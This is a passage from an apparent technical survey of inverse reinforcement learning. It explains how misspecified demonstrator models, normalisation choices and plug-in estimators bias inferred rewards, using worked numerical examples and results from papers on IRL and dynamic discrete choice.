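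A learned absorbing reward is the closest to neutral because the demonstrations determine whether ending is good. But it requires the expert's and the learner's recordings to mark endings in the same way. If a human operator stops recording when the block is in place, and the software does not log this as a terminal state, only the learner's data will contain the absorbing state. The discriminator will then score that state near zero, and the learner will avoid finishing the task. Using a single absorbing state also treats all endings as alike, which is wrong whenever an episode can end in either success or failure.

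The experiments behind the other remedies rarely test neutrality. Al-Hafez and colleagues used tasks that end early in failure, Scherer and colleagues used tasks that end early in success, and Jena and colleagues used only tasks with a goal to reach. Kostrikov and colleagues tested their correction both on robots that must stay upright and on arms that must finish quickly, so their results are the best evidence that one method can handle both kinds of task. A designer who knows what an ending means in a particular task can reasonably choose the sign of the reward to match, but the sign is then part of the task description and not something the algorithm learned.

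## When the demonstrator is modelled wrongly

Handling episode endings correctly does not help an observer who misunderstands how the demonstrator makes decisions. IRL works by running a model of the demonstrator backwards. The observer assumes a rule $f$ that turns a reward into a policy, sees a policy $\pi$, and returns a reward $\hat r$ for which $f(\hat r)=\pi$. If the demonstrator has the reward $r$ and follows a different rule $g$, the observer ends up solving

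$$f(\hat r)=g(r).$$

The data fix the policy, so any difference between $f$ and $g$ has to go into $\hat r$.

A good fit does not show that $f$ is right, because any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward. If the observer puts no limits on the reward, then in any one environment the soft-optimal model can perfectly fit the behaviour of a person with false beliefs or a bad habit.

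### The wrong amount of noise

Multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same number leaves the policy unchanged. An observer who assumes a temperature of $\beta'$ when the true one is $\beta$ therefore recovers every advantage multiplied by $\beta'/\beta$, which preserves the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for maximum causal entropy IRL, a wrong temperature is the only mistake in modelling the demonstrator that preserves this ranking.

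The mistake matters when someone combines the inferred reward with a quantity measured in the original units. Suppose a good action is worth 1 more than a bad one and $\beta=1$, so the person chooses it 73% of the time. An observer who assumes $\beta=0.5$ infers a gap of 0.5. If an employer adds a bonus of 0.75 to the bad action, the person will choose the good one 56% of the time, but the observer predicts 38%.

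Noise that varies between situations distorts the relative sizes of the inferred reward differences as well as their overall scale. If the same person faces another choice with a reward gap of 1 when tired, and $\beta$ is then 2, they choose the better option only 62% of the time. An observer who assumes $\beta=1$ throughout concludes that the second choice matters half as much to the person as the first.

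Assuming the wrong form of noise can also reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a person can leave, which ends the episode with no reward, or enter a room, which earns 0.3. In the room they press one of two buttons, neither of which earns anything, and the episode ends. There is no discounting. The person is Boltzmann-rational, so they choose with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q^*/\beta)$ and get no entropy bonus. With $\beta=1$, they enter 57% of the time. An observer who assumes the person is soft-optimal adds an entropy bonus of $\log 2=0.69$ to the value of entering, because the person can choose either button. To match the observed choices, the observer must then set $\hat r+0.69=0.3$. The inferred reward for entering is −0.39, and an agent that maximises it will leave.

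The Boltzmann model is more robust to misspecification. It assigns zero advantage to the most frequent action and negative advantage to the others. The learned reward therefore has the right optimal policies whenever the demonstrator's most frequent actions are the best ones, whatever the exact frequencies. Skalse and Abate prove that, among demonstrators who sometimes take every action, this guarantee holds only for those whose most frequent actions are the best ones. They also prove that the model of a strictly optimal expert has no robustness to misspecification.

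### A discount factor that reverses a preference

A demonstrator repeatedly chooses between a small gift now, worth 1 to them, and a large gift three steps later, worth 1.5. They are soft-optimal with $\beta=1$ and discount future rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step, so the large gift is worth $1.5\times 0.8^3=0.77$ when they choose. The small gift has an advantage of 0.23, and they take it 56% of the time.

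The observer knows that the small gift is worth 1 and that $\beta=1$, but assumes a discount factor of 0.99. To explain the choices, the value $\hat y$ of the large gift has to satisfy

$$1-0.99^3\,\hat y=0.23,$$

which gives $\hat y=0.79$. The observer has mistaken impatience for a weaker liking of the large gift, and concludes that the person prefers the small one. If someone offers both gifts immediately, the person will take the large one 62% of the time, while the observer predicts 45%. Watching more choices between now and later only makes the observer surer of the 0.79.

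That example needed a sizeable mistake about $\gamma$, but *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a reward with nearly correct policies. Skalse and Abate had expected in their 2022 paper that it would give one. However small the error in $\gamma$, some true rewards lead to a learned reward whose STARC distance from the truth is about 0.5 or more. In the version of STARC they use, 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards, where 0 degrees means the same ranking of policies and 180 degrees the opposite ranking. The theorem covers strictly optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal demonstrators, in any environment where actions make some difference to what happens next.

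Potential shaping explains the result. Let $\gamma'$ be the observer's discount factor and $\gamma$ the demonstrator's. Then

$$\Phi(s)-\gamma'\Phi(s')=\big[\Phi(s)-\gamma\Phi(s')\big]+(\gamma-\gamma')\Phi(s').$$

The left-hand side cancels along every trajectory for the observer and has no effect on behaviour, but only the part in square brackets cancels for the demonstrator. If $\gamma'=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.98$, entering a state with a potential of 100 leaves an uncancelled reward of −1. A small error in the discount factor can therefore have a large effect when the reward contains large terms that almost cancel.

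The theorem concerns the worst case, and many real rewards may not contain such terms. In the corridor, if only docking earns a reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the class of rewards in this way can avoid the problem, but the observer needs a reason to believe the restriction holds. Measuring the discount factor instead is also difficult, since published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

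### False beliefs about the environment

According to Rawat and Rust, both econometrics and IRL assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about what their actions will do. An observer who uses the true dynamics therefore also assumes that the demonstrator knows them.

Suppose a raffle ticket costs 1 and the prize is worth 4 to a certain person. The chance of winning is 50%, but the person thinks it is 10%. A ticket is worth $0.1\times 4-1=-0.6$ to them, so with $\beta=1$ they buy one 35% of the time. An observer who assumes the person knows the true chance solves $0.5\,\hat v-1=-0.6$ and concludes the prize is worth only 0.8 to them. If a shop sold the prize outright for 1, the person would buy it 95% of the time, but the observer predicts 45%.

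Skalse and Abate prove the same kind of worst-case result for dynamics as for discount factors, so even a very small error in the transition probabilities can lead to a badly wrong reward. This is because shifting reward between outcomes can leave the expected reward unchanged under one set of probabilities but not under another. If two outcomes are equally likely, adding 100 to the reward for one and subtracting 100 from the other doesn't change the expected reward. If the demonstrator believes the first has a 51% chance, the same change raises the expected reward by 2.

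The learner can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator had. If it doesn't know that the lift is broken, it may infer that someone who takes the stairs enjoys climbing. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, which found that assuming the wrong set of options can have catastrophic effects on the inferred reward.

### Biases that repeat

A noise model accounts for random mistakes, but systematic ones are harder to handle. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that repeated suboptimal actions distort inference that assumes noisy rationality.

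Time inconsistency is a common example. Suppose a person discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward $d$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+d)$. Sleeping late gives a reward of 2 at step 4, and a morning run gives a reward of 3 at step 6. The night before, at step 0, the discounted value of sleeping late is $2/5=0.40$ and that of the run is $3/7=0.43$, so the person sets an alarm. At step 4, the values are 2 for sleeping late and $3/3=1$ for the run, so the person turns the alarm off.

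An ordinary discounter with these two rewards would never change their mind, because the run is worth $1.5\gamma^2$ times as much as sleep however far away both are. If the pattern repeats every day, an observer who assumes ordinary discounting has to treat one of the choices as a repeated mistake or add another reward, such as enjoyment of setting alarms. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman avoided this by including hyperbolic discounting in the model and inferring the bias and the preferences together.

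Chan, Critch and Dragan have shown that irrationality can also help reward inference. In the alarm example, if the observer knows the weighting rule, setting the alarm shows that the run is worth more than 1.4 times as much as sleep, and turning it off shows that it is worth less than 3 times as much. An ordinary discounter would make the same choice both times, which would give only a lower or an upper limit. But an observer with the wrong model of the bias would derive the wrong limits.

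### Treating luck as a choice

The original maximum entropy method, which weights whole trajectories, treats chance outcomes as partly under the demonstrator's control. Freire and colleagues built a diagnostic task, RiskyPath, to expose this error. The agent can take a safe route to the goal through a middle state, or a shortcut that is equally likely to lead to the goal or to a trap. Each step at the goal earns 1 and each step in the trap earns −100.

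An episode lasts five steps, and the agent stays in the goal or the trap after reaching it. If the agent collects a reward at every step, starting with zero in the initial state, the safe route returns 3. A lucky gamble reaches the goal one step sooner and returns 4, and an unlucky one returns −400. The trajectory-level model gives each outcome a probability proportional to $\exp(\text{return})$, so the three weights are $e^3$, $e^4$ and $e^{-400}$. Even with the true reward, the model predicts a successful gamble 73% of the time. Multiplying the weight of each gamble outcome by its 50% chance lowers this only to 58%. The trap barely affects either figure, because the model treats an unlucky gamble as a trajectory the agent could have chosen to avoid, and so gives it almost no probability.

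A real expert always takes the safe route, so the method has to change the reward to explain this. For the safe route to have a probability of 99%, the reward for a step in the middle state has to exceed the reward for a step at the goal by about $\log 99=4.6$, when the true reward for the middle state is 1 lower than for the goal. An agent that maximised this learned reward and could wait in the middle state would never go to the goal.

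Maximum causal entropy IRL makes the agent choose before it knows the outcome. The two methods value the gamble differently:

$$\text{trajectory-level: }\ \log E\big[e^{V(s')}\big],\qquad\text{causal: }\ E[V(s')].$$

With the 50% odds included, the trajectory-level value of the gamble is $\log(\tfrac12e^4+\tfrac12e^{-400})=3.3$, above the safe route's 3, while the causal value is $\tfrac12(4)+\tfrac12(-400)=-198$. With the causal value, the true reward explains why the expert never gambles, so the method does not need to infer a nonexistent bonus for the middle state.

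As Freire and colleagues expected, the trajectory-level method performed poorly on RiskyPath in their tests, and the causal version performed well. GAIL and the other methods that score individual state-action pairs also avoided the problem. The causal version suits an expert who understands the odds, but it would infer the wrong reward from a gambler who actually overrates lucky outcomes.

### How small errors become large ones

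The examples so far changed one part of the model at a time, but Skalse and Abate also give a general test. If the assumed model $f$ would recover the right ranking of policies when correct, as the soft-optimal and Boltzmann models do, then the error in the inferred reward stays within $\epsilon$ exactly when the real demonstrator behaves like an $f$-type demonstrator whose reward is within $\epsilon$ of the true one. Someone who pursues nearly the right goal in the way $f$ describes therefore passes, but someone with the right goal and a bias that $f$ omits may fail.

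A model that predicts nearly the right behaviour can still give a reward that is far from the right one. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model of behaviour rules this out under their measure of distance between rewards. In a choice between two actions with $\beta=1$, a reward gap of 0.01 gives the first action a probability of 50.25%, and a gap of −0.01 gives it 49.75%, so the policies are almost the same even though the preferences are opposite. Fixing the overall size of the reward does not help, because most of that size can come from shaping that leaves behaviour unchanged.

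This result is often less serious than it sounds, because Skalse and Abate's distance ignores scale. Confusing a gap of 0.01 with one of −0.01 counts as the largest possible error, even though acting on the wrong preference loses only 0.01. They acknowledge that other measures may allow weaker guarantees.

An earlier analysis by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan relied on stronger assumptions. As Skalse and Abate describe it, they measured the ordinary distance between rewards and assumed that a single reward fits the data best. Many of their results also required strong log-concavity, meaning that the log-likelihood curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. This limits how far an error in the predicted behaviour can shift the estimate, because the shift is roughly the error divided by the curvature. In the two-action example the curvature is $p(1-p)$, so getting the probability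 wrong by 0.005 shifts the estimated gap by 0.02 at $p=0.5$, but by about 0.5 at $p=0.99$. Skalse and Abate object that real problems seldom have a single best-fitting reward, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity is typical.

### Can behaviour reveal the planner as well?

If wrong assumptions about the demonstrator are so costly, an obvious idea is to infer the demonstrator's way of deciding from the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is impossible without further assumptions. They call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner, and they allow the observer to know the person's policy perfectly. Their argument has four premises:

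1. Behaviour rules out a combination of planner and reward only if that combination would have produced different behaviour.
2. For every reward, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour.
3. Some absurd combinations that fit the behaviour are about as simple as any that do.
4. A sensible combination is more complex than those, and about as complex as its own opposite.

They conclude that neither behaviour nor a preference for simple explanations picks out the sensible combination.

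Any reward can fit the observed policy, because a planner that ignores its reward and always outputs that policy is compatible with every reward, including zero. Watching the person in more environments does not help, because the planner can reproduce what the person does there too. Under a correct model, by contrast, observing an optimal agent under enough different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity.

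To measure simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. They give three absurd combinations:

- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero
- a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

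The shortest program for any of the absurd combinations of planner and reward is only slightly longer than the shortest program for the policy. No compatible combination can have a much shorter program than the policy does, because applying the combination's planner to its reward gives the policy. The absurd combinations are therefore close to the shortest possible in any programming language that can express these steps briefly.

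We form the opposite of a combination of planner and reward by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back. In the corridor, a competent robot rewarded for docking behaves exactly like a perfectly incompetent one rewarded for staying out. The extra minus signs barely lengthen the program.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible combinations are more complex, but do not prove it. They point out that a realistic planner must specify the size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what counts as rational also differ between cultures, between people and even within one person over time, so behaviour alone does not seem to contain all this information. The claim about complexity is the least certain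 step in the argument, but the argument doesn't depend on it entirely. Even if a sensible combination were the simplest, its opposite would be nearly as simple, and a small difference in program length could easily depend on the choice of programming language.

Some critics have proposed measuring simplicity differently. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well as program length doesn't exclude the planner that ignores its reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three absurd combinations, but Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that someone could build new ones by using one of the three in some states and another in other states.

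If behaviour excludes no rewards, an agent that learns from it could incur a severe loss. Applying a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann note that whatever policy the agent follows, some possible reward makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss, and the behaviour cannot rule that reward out. However, the theorem applies to an observer who assumes nothing about the planner, and every practical IRL method makes some assumptions. The argument still seems to show that the data alone cannot justify those assumptions.

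### What could settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann's own answer is to add normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Since the impossibility result also applies to these judgements, people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour alone.

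Such an assumption can be quite weak, for example that the person takes the best action more often than any other. This excludes the perfectly incompetent robot, and Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that the Boltzmann model then recovers the right optimal policies, provided the person takes each action at least some of the time. The assumption fails for the person who turns off the alarm every morning, if setting the alarm reflects what they really want.

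Another possibility is to learn part of the planner from data, as Shah and colleagues did. Their method starts with a flexible, many-parameter planner close to noisy rationality, then adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. The starting point supplies the normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early version of this work as a promising first try. Shah and colleagues also consider supervised learning of the planner, which requires examples of behaviour where the reward is already known. If someone's goal is clear in one set of tasks, the observer can learn how they plan there and use that planner to infer their goals in other tasks, but only if they make decisions the same way in both.

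The observer could also look inside the decision process. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a strong hand. She might want to win money or to flatter Bob by losing, and in this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. One algorithm estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates the chance from Bob's confident play and calls if it is below one half. Both algorithms call, so the observer can't infer Alice's motive from her action, but could infer it from the code if the variable that appears to represent her chance of winning really does. Establishing what the parts of a human brain represent is itself a hard problem.

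Asking people what they want provides another kind of evidence, but answers are also behaviour, and interpreting them requires assuming that people usually answer sincerely and know their own minds. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values. Skalse and Abate still recommend combining IRL with other sources of data, which seems sensible where the sources are likely to fail in different ways.

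### Demonstrators who are still learning

A person may also act against their preferences because they have not yet discovered what is best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several film genres before finding that they like thrillers. A recommendation system that treats every early choice as informed will misjudge their taste.

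One of the two kinds of learner studied is a no-regret learner, which may start badly, but whose average shortfall from the best available reward shrinks towards zero. If no choice affects later ones, the observer can guess that the learner's most recent action is the best one. When the learner's total shortfall after $T$ choices is at most $f(T)$, the total loss from acting on these guesses is at most $1+f(T)$. For example, if $f(T)=\sqrt T$, the total loss after 10,000 choices is at most 101, or about 0.01 per choice.

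The observer cannot in general tell how much worse the other actions are than the best one. A no-regret learner may settle on the best action almost immediately and then behave the same way whether the alternatives are slightly worse or terrible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for every method there is some no-regret learner for which the error in the method's reward estimates does not shrink on average.

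The other kind of learner chooses noisily according to its current estimate of the rewards, and that estimate converges to the truth. How often it takes each action continues to depend on the size of the gaps between rewards, so the observer can recover the reward values from these frequencies, up to an additive constant. Suppose the true gap between two actions is 1 and $\beta=1$, but the learner picks at random for the first 100 choices. The gap estimated from the frequencies is 0.47 after 200 choices and 0.99 after 10,000. More data therefore remove the error caused by early ignorance, but not the error caused by a wrong discount factor or a lasting false belief. This guarantee does not cover a person who stops exploring too soon and never corrects a mistake.

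### Several imperfect demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible, with no model of the demonstrator's noise. The method keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit.

In one example, a task has two stages, each with two actions. The observer knows that one action in each stage earns a reward and that the two rewards add up to 1, but not which actions they are or how the reward is divided. Each stage is actually worth 0.5. One demonstrator always gets the first stage right and guesses in the second, and the other does the reverse. Each loses 0.25 on average, and the observer knows that neither loses more than this.

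Suppose a candidate reward reverses the first stage and makes it worth $w$. The first specialist would then lose all of $w$ plus half of the remaining $1-w$, a total of at least 0.5, which exceeds the limit and rules out the candidate. The second specialist likewise rules out any reversal of the second stage. Under the remaining rewards, neither stage can be worth more than 0.5 without exceeding a limit, so each must be worth exactly 0.5, and the observer recovers the true reward without seeing anyone do the whole task well.

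Kim and colleagues prove general versions of this. If some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and the demonstrators' limits are small, the truly optimal behaviour is nearly optimal under every remaining reward. With enough variety among the demonstrators, this can hold even if none of them is near-optimal. Kim and colleagues also construct data on which a maximum entropy method and a ranking-based method each have a constant error, even though Kim and colleagues' own bound is arbitrarily small.

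The method replaces one assumption about the demonstrator with another. In the example, a limit of 0.2 would exclude the true reward and leave no candidates, while a limit of 0.6 would let some reversed rewards back in. Kim and colleagues assume that the limits never exclude the true rewards, so someone has to know how badly each demonstrator performs before knowing the exact reward.

### The error that remains

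Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound that separates sampling error from the error caused by a wrong model of the demonstrator. They consider an expert who acts soft-optimally for a reward $\tilde r$ that is close to the true reward $r$. The data then come from a correct model with the wrong reward in it, and the estimate converges to $\tilde r$. Up to constant factors, the loss from using the learned reward in any of the available environments is at most

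$$\text{estimation error}+\varepsilon_{\text{mis}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ is the most that the expert's own behaviour loses under $r$ in any of those environments. The estimation error shrinks as the observer collects more demonstrations, but $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ stays the same. In their words, "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias."

In the two-action example, suppose the true gap is 1 but the expert acts as if it were 0.8, with $\beta=1$. The expert then loses about 0.004 per choice, counting the entropy bonus. Sampling error adds about $1/(2N)$ after $N$ demonstrations, which falls below 0.004 once $N$ passes about 120. Further demonstrations soon bring little improvement, but they do make the observer more confident. After 10,000 choices, a 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.76 to 0.84, which excludes the true value of 1.

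A wrong temperature is a special case because it is equivalent to rescaling the reward. Villin and colleagues show that the resulting loss grows at most with the square of the relative error in $1/\beta$, so a 10% error contributes a factor of 0.01 to this bound and a 50% error contributes a factor of 0.25.

These losses are small because the expert was nearly right. The bound also assumes that a single reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment, which may not hold when the expert has false beliefs. The person who thought the raffle had a 10% chance of winning seemed to value the prize at 0.8 when the true chance was 50%. If they hold the same belief about a raffle with a true chance of 20%, they will seem to value the same prize at 2. Data from either raffle alone would fit the observer's model perfectly. By comparing the two, the observer can tell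 that something is wrong, but not whether the mistake concerns the person's beliefs, tastes or way of making decisions.

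## Bias introduced by the estimation procedure

Even if the observer has the right model of the demonstrator, including the temperature, the discount factor and the demonstrator's beliefs, the recovered reward can be systematically wrong because of how the estimator infers rewards from choices. Some of these errors shrink with more data, but too slowly for ordinary error bars to be valid, while others remain no matter how much data is collected.

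### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists have studied these errors for decades in dynamic discrete choice models, which describe the same behaviour as soft-optimal IRL. A founding application is John Rust's 1987 study of how Harold Zurcher decided when to replace bus engines. Rust's method, the nested fixed-point algorithm, has two loops. The outer loop searches for the values of a few reward parameters, such as the cost of a new engine, that make the observed choices most probable. For each set of values the outer loop tries, the inner loop solves the whole decision problem. Kang calls this the right approach statistically, but the inner loop requires a lot of computation. If eight numbers describe the state and each can take ten values, the inner loop must solve for 100 million states every time.

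In 1993, Hotz and Miller introduced a way to estimate the reward without the inner loop that repeatedly solves the decision problem. In a soft-optimal model, the log-ratio of two actions' probabilities equals the difference between their Q-values (at temperature 1, assumed from here on). An analyst can therefore estimate how often people choose each action, convert these frequencies into value differences, and use those differences to infer the reward. However, errors in the estimated frequencies and dynamics carry over into the inferred reward.

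Economists care about such errors because they use the reward to predict behaviour under untried policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so researchers could not measure the effect of a cut directly from past data. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Bias in the estimated preferences would have carried over into these predictions.

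### When the fixed reward is false

Choices alone determine the reward only up to potential shaping, so the analyst needs a normalisation to get a single answer. The usual normalisation fixes the reward of one action, called the anchor, at a known value in every state, often zero. A more general version fixes the average reward under some reference policy.

A false normalisation changes some rewards more than others. Suppose a bus engine is either new or worn. Running a new engine earns 1 and leaves it worn, and running a worn one earns 0. Replacing the engine costs 2 if it is new and 3 if it is worn, because a new engine has a higher resale value. After a replacement, the next period starts with a new engine. With a discount factor of 0.9, a soft-optimal manager runs the engine 89% of the time in either state.

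The third column below shows the rewards an analyst gets by fixing the reward for replacement at zero. The last column shows the compatible reward with the smallest average squared value over the manager's own choices.

| Choice | True reward | Replacement fixed at 0 | Smallest average square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a new engine | 1 | 2.1 | −0.80 |
| Run a worn engine | 0 | 2.1 | 0.24 |
| Replace a new engine | −2 | 0 | −1.96 |
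| Replace a worn engine | −3 | 0 | −0.92 |

All three rewards produce the same behaviour. But wear costs the company 1 per period under the true reward and nothing under the reward in the third column. In the last column, running a worn engine is better than running a new one. The least-squares rule pulls the rewards for common choices towards zero most strongly, and the manager spends most periods running a worn engine.

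The error has a simple form. Let $k(s)$ be the anchor's true reward in state $s$. Fixing it at zero adds a shaping term with the potential

$$\Phi(s)=-E\big[k(s_0)+\gamma k(s_1)+\gamma^2k(s_2)+\cdots\big],$$

where the agent starts in $s$ and always takes the anchor action. Here the potential is 20 for a new engine and 21 for a worn one. If replacement cost 2 in both states, the potential would be 20 in both and every reward would rise by 2, which is harmless as long as the process never ends. The distortion comes from the way the anchor's true reward varies between states.

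A false normalisation does not change comparisons between policies if the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. If the engine starts out new, always running it is worth 21 more than always replacing it under all three rewards. The analyst can also correctly predict what the manager would do if the company banned the replacement of new engines, because removing an action does not change the shaping terms.

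The comparison fails when the dynamics change. Suppose a manufacturer offers an engine that never wears out. For a company that always runs its engines, the true gain is 9, since the return rises from 1 to 10. The analyst who wrongly fixed replacement at zero estimates a gain of zero, and the least-squares reward implies a loss of about 9.4. The manager would run the new engine 95% of the time, but the analyst who fixed replacement at zero still predicts 89%.

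*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* uses least squares to choose a reward and acknowledges that this selects one representative of the rewards that fit the behavior, without removing the ambiguity. An anchor has the advantage that someone can check it, as when an accountant knows what an engine may cost. Nobody can independently verify that a manager's reward has the smallest average square.

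### One classification and a few regressions

Once a normalisation is chosen, a formula gives the reward from the policy. Van der Laan and colleagues' *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) turns this formula into a two-stage method called GenPQR. Let $\mu$ be the reference policy and $g(s)$ its known average reward in state $s$. When the normalisation uses an anchor action, $\mu$ always takes that action.

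The first stage trains a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, which gives an estimate of $\log\pi(a|s)$. The second stage treats $\log\pi-g$ as a reward and evaluates the reference policy under it:

$$Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)-g(s)+\gamma\,E\Big[\sum_{a'}\mu(a'|s')\,Q(s',a')\Big].$$

A standard regression program can solve this equation. It starts with $Q=0$, computes the right-hand side for every recorded transition, fits a new $Q$ to the results and repeats. The reward is then

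$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\mu(a'|s)\,Q(s,a')+g(s).$$

For the bus manager, $\log\pi$ is −0.12 for running and −2.22 for replacing. With replacement as the anchor and $g=0$, the Q-value of replacing is $-2.22/(1-0.9)$, or about −22.2. The Q-value of running is $-0.12+0.9\times(-22.2)$, or about −20.1. The difference is the 2.1 in the table. If the analyst enters the true replacement costs as $g$, the same steps recover the true rewards.

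### How first-stage errors reach the reward

GenPQR is a plug-in method: it inserts an estimated policy into a formula that is exact only for the true one. If the classifier estimates the probability of replacing a new engine as 10.0% instead of 10.9%, and gets everything else right, the logarithm of that probability is off by 0.09. The Bellman equation adds up this error over all future periods, so the Q-value of replacing a new engine is off by 0.87, about ten times as much. Most of this error cancels when the last step subtracts one Q-value from another, but the estimated reward for running is still 2.28 with a new engine and 2.18 with a worn one, instead of 2.1 for both. The reward for running a worn engine is wrong even though the classifier's estimates for worn engines were exact.

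The logarithm magnifies errors in small probabilities, as in the earlier two-action example, so practitioners often set a minimum for their probability estimates. The GenPQR experiments used a minimum of 1%. This keeps the calculation stable, but it raises the estimate for an action with a true probability of 0.1% to ten times the true value, an error of 2.3 in the logarithm.

With simple frequencies, these errors are mostly random. Curvature in the logarithm adds a systematic error of about $-(1-p)/(2Np)$, but for $p=0.1$ and $N=100$ choices this is only −0.045, compared with a standard error of 0.3. Flexible methods such as neural networks smooth their predictions across similar states, which reduces noise but adds some bias. That bias can shrink more slowly than the random error, so with a large dataset it may account for most of the error in the reward.

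The GenPQR paper bounds the error in the reward with separate terms for the two stages. The bound grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$ and with $1/\sqrt{p_{\min}}$, where $p_{\min}$ is a lower limit on the action probabilities. It also grows with the square root of the largest ratio between the reference policy's probability for an action and the expert's. If the expert takes the anchor action only 5% of the time, this ratio is 20 and its square root is about 4.5. If the expert's own policy serves as the reference, the ratio is 1, but the analyst must then know the expert's average reward in each state.

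In simulations with a true zero-reward anchor, the paper compares GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method by Geng and colleagues that estimates values from only those transitions in which the expert took the anchor action. Both methods started from the same estimated policy. The figures are mean squared errors in the reward over 100 runs:

| Expert trajectories | Share of anchor actions | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
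|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR is largest where anchor actions are scarce. With 2,500 trajectories and 40 actions instead of five, the anchor appeared only about 800 times. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5 because its regressions use data from every action.

Another experiment used two samples of data instead of an anchor. The first showed what the expert did, but not the rewards, in an environment with 20 actions. The second contained states and rewards but not actions, which is enough to estimate the expert's average reward in each state. Combining the samples did no better than GenPQR with an anchor when the second had 100 trajectories, but cut the error from 0.44 to 0.21 when it had 5,000. When the experimenters supplied the exact policy and average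 rewards, the second-stage regressions alone still produced an error of 0.10.

### Correcting first-stage error

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, aim at valid confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward, such as the gain from switching to another policy. Their estimator starts with the plug-in answer and adds a correction. The part of the correction that deals with the policy is

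$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\alpha(s_i,a_i)-\sum_a\hat\pi(a|s_i)\,\alpha(s_i,a)\Big].$$

The weight $\alpha(s,a)$ measures how sensitive the answer is to the log-probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The correction compares the expert's actions with those the fitted policy $\hat\pi$ predicts. If $\hat\pi$ is right, the two agree on average and the correction is close to zero. A second part does the same for the estimated dynamics. Researchers already use such corrections to evaluate policies with observed rewards, and van der Laan and colleagues show how to apply them to inverse reinforcement learning.

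The arithmetic is easy to follow for one action in one state. Suppose its true probability is 10%, but a smoothed classifier says 12%, and the analyst wants its logarithm. The plug-in answer is $\log 0.12=-2.12$, while the truth is −2.30. The weight $\alpha$ is $1/0.12$ for this action and zero for the others. If the expert takes the action in 10% of a separate large sample, the correction is $0.10/0.12-1=-0.17$. The corrected answer is −2.29, so the error falls from 0.18 to less than 0.02. (With only one state, the analyst could simply use the 10% frequency. The correction is useful when there are too many states to count choices in each.)

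The correction leaves an error of roughly half the square of the original. Similarly, in the general theorem, the remaining error consists of squares and products of the first-stage errors, such as the error in the log-policy times the error in the weights. An analyst with 10,000 trajectories might have a first-stage error of 0.1 and a sampling error of 0.01. Without the correction, a confidence interval based on the sampling error would be far too narrow. With it, the remaining error is around 0.01, about the same size as the sampling error. The remaining error becomes negligible as data accumulate only if it shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt N$, which it does if every first-stage error shrinks faster than $N^{-1/4}$.

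The correction is less effective when the error is large. If the true probability is 0.1% and the analyst uses the floor of 1%, the correction reduces the error in the logarithm only from 2.3 to 1.4. The weights are also large for rare actions (100 for an action with a probability of 1%), so a few recorded choices can dominate the result. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore assume overlap, meaning that every action has at least some fixed probability in every state. They also assume positive lower limits on the densities of states and transitions, which fails for a robot that can reach only nearby positions in one step. The analyst has to fit the first stage on separate trajectories, since a classifier tends to fit its training data too closely.

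The correction does not remove bias caused by a false anchor or a wrong discount factor, so its confidence intervals can still narrow around the wrong value.

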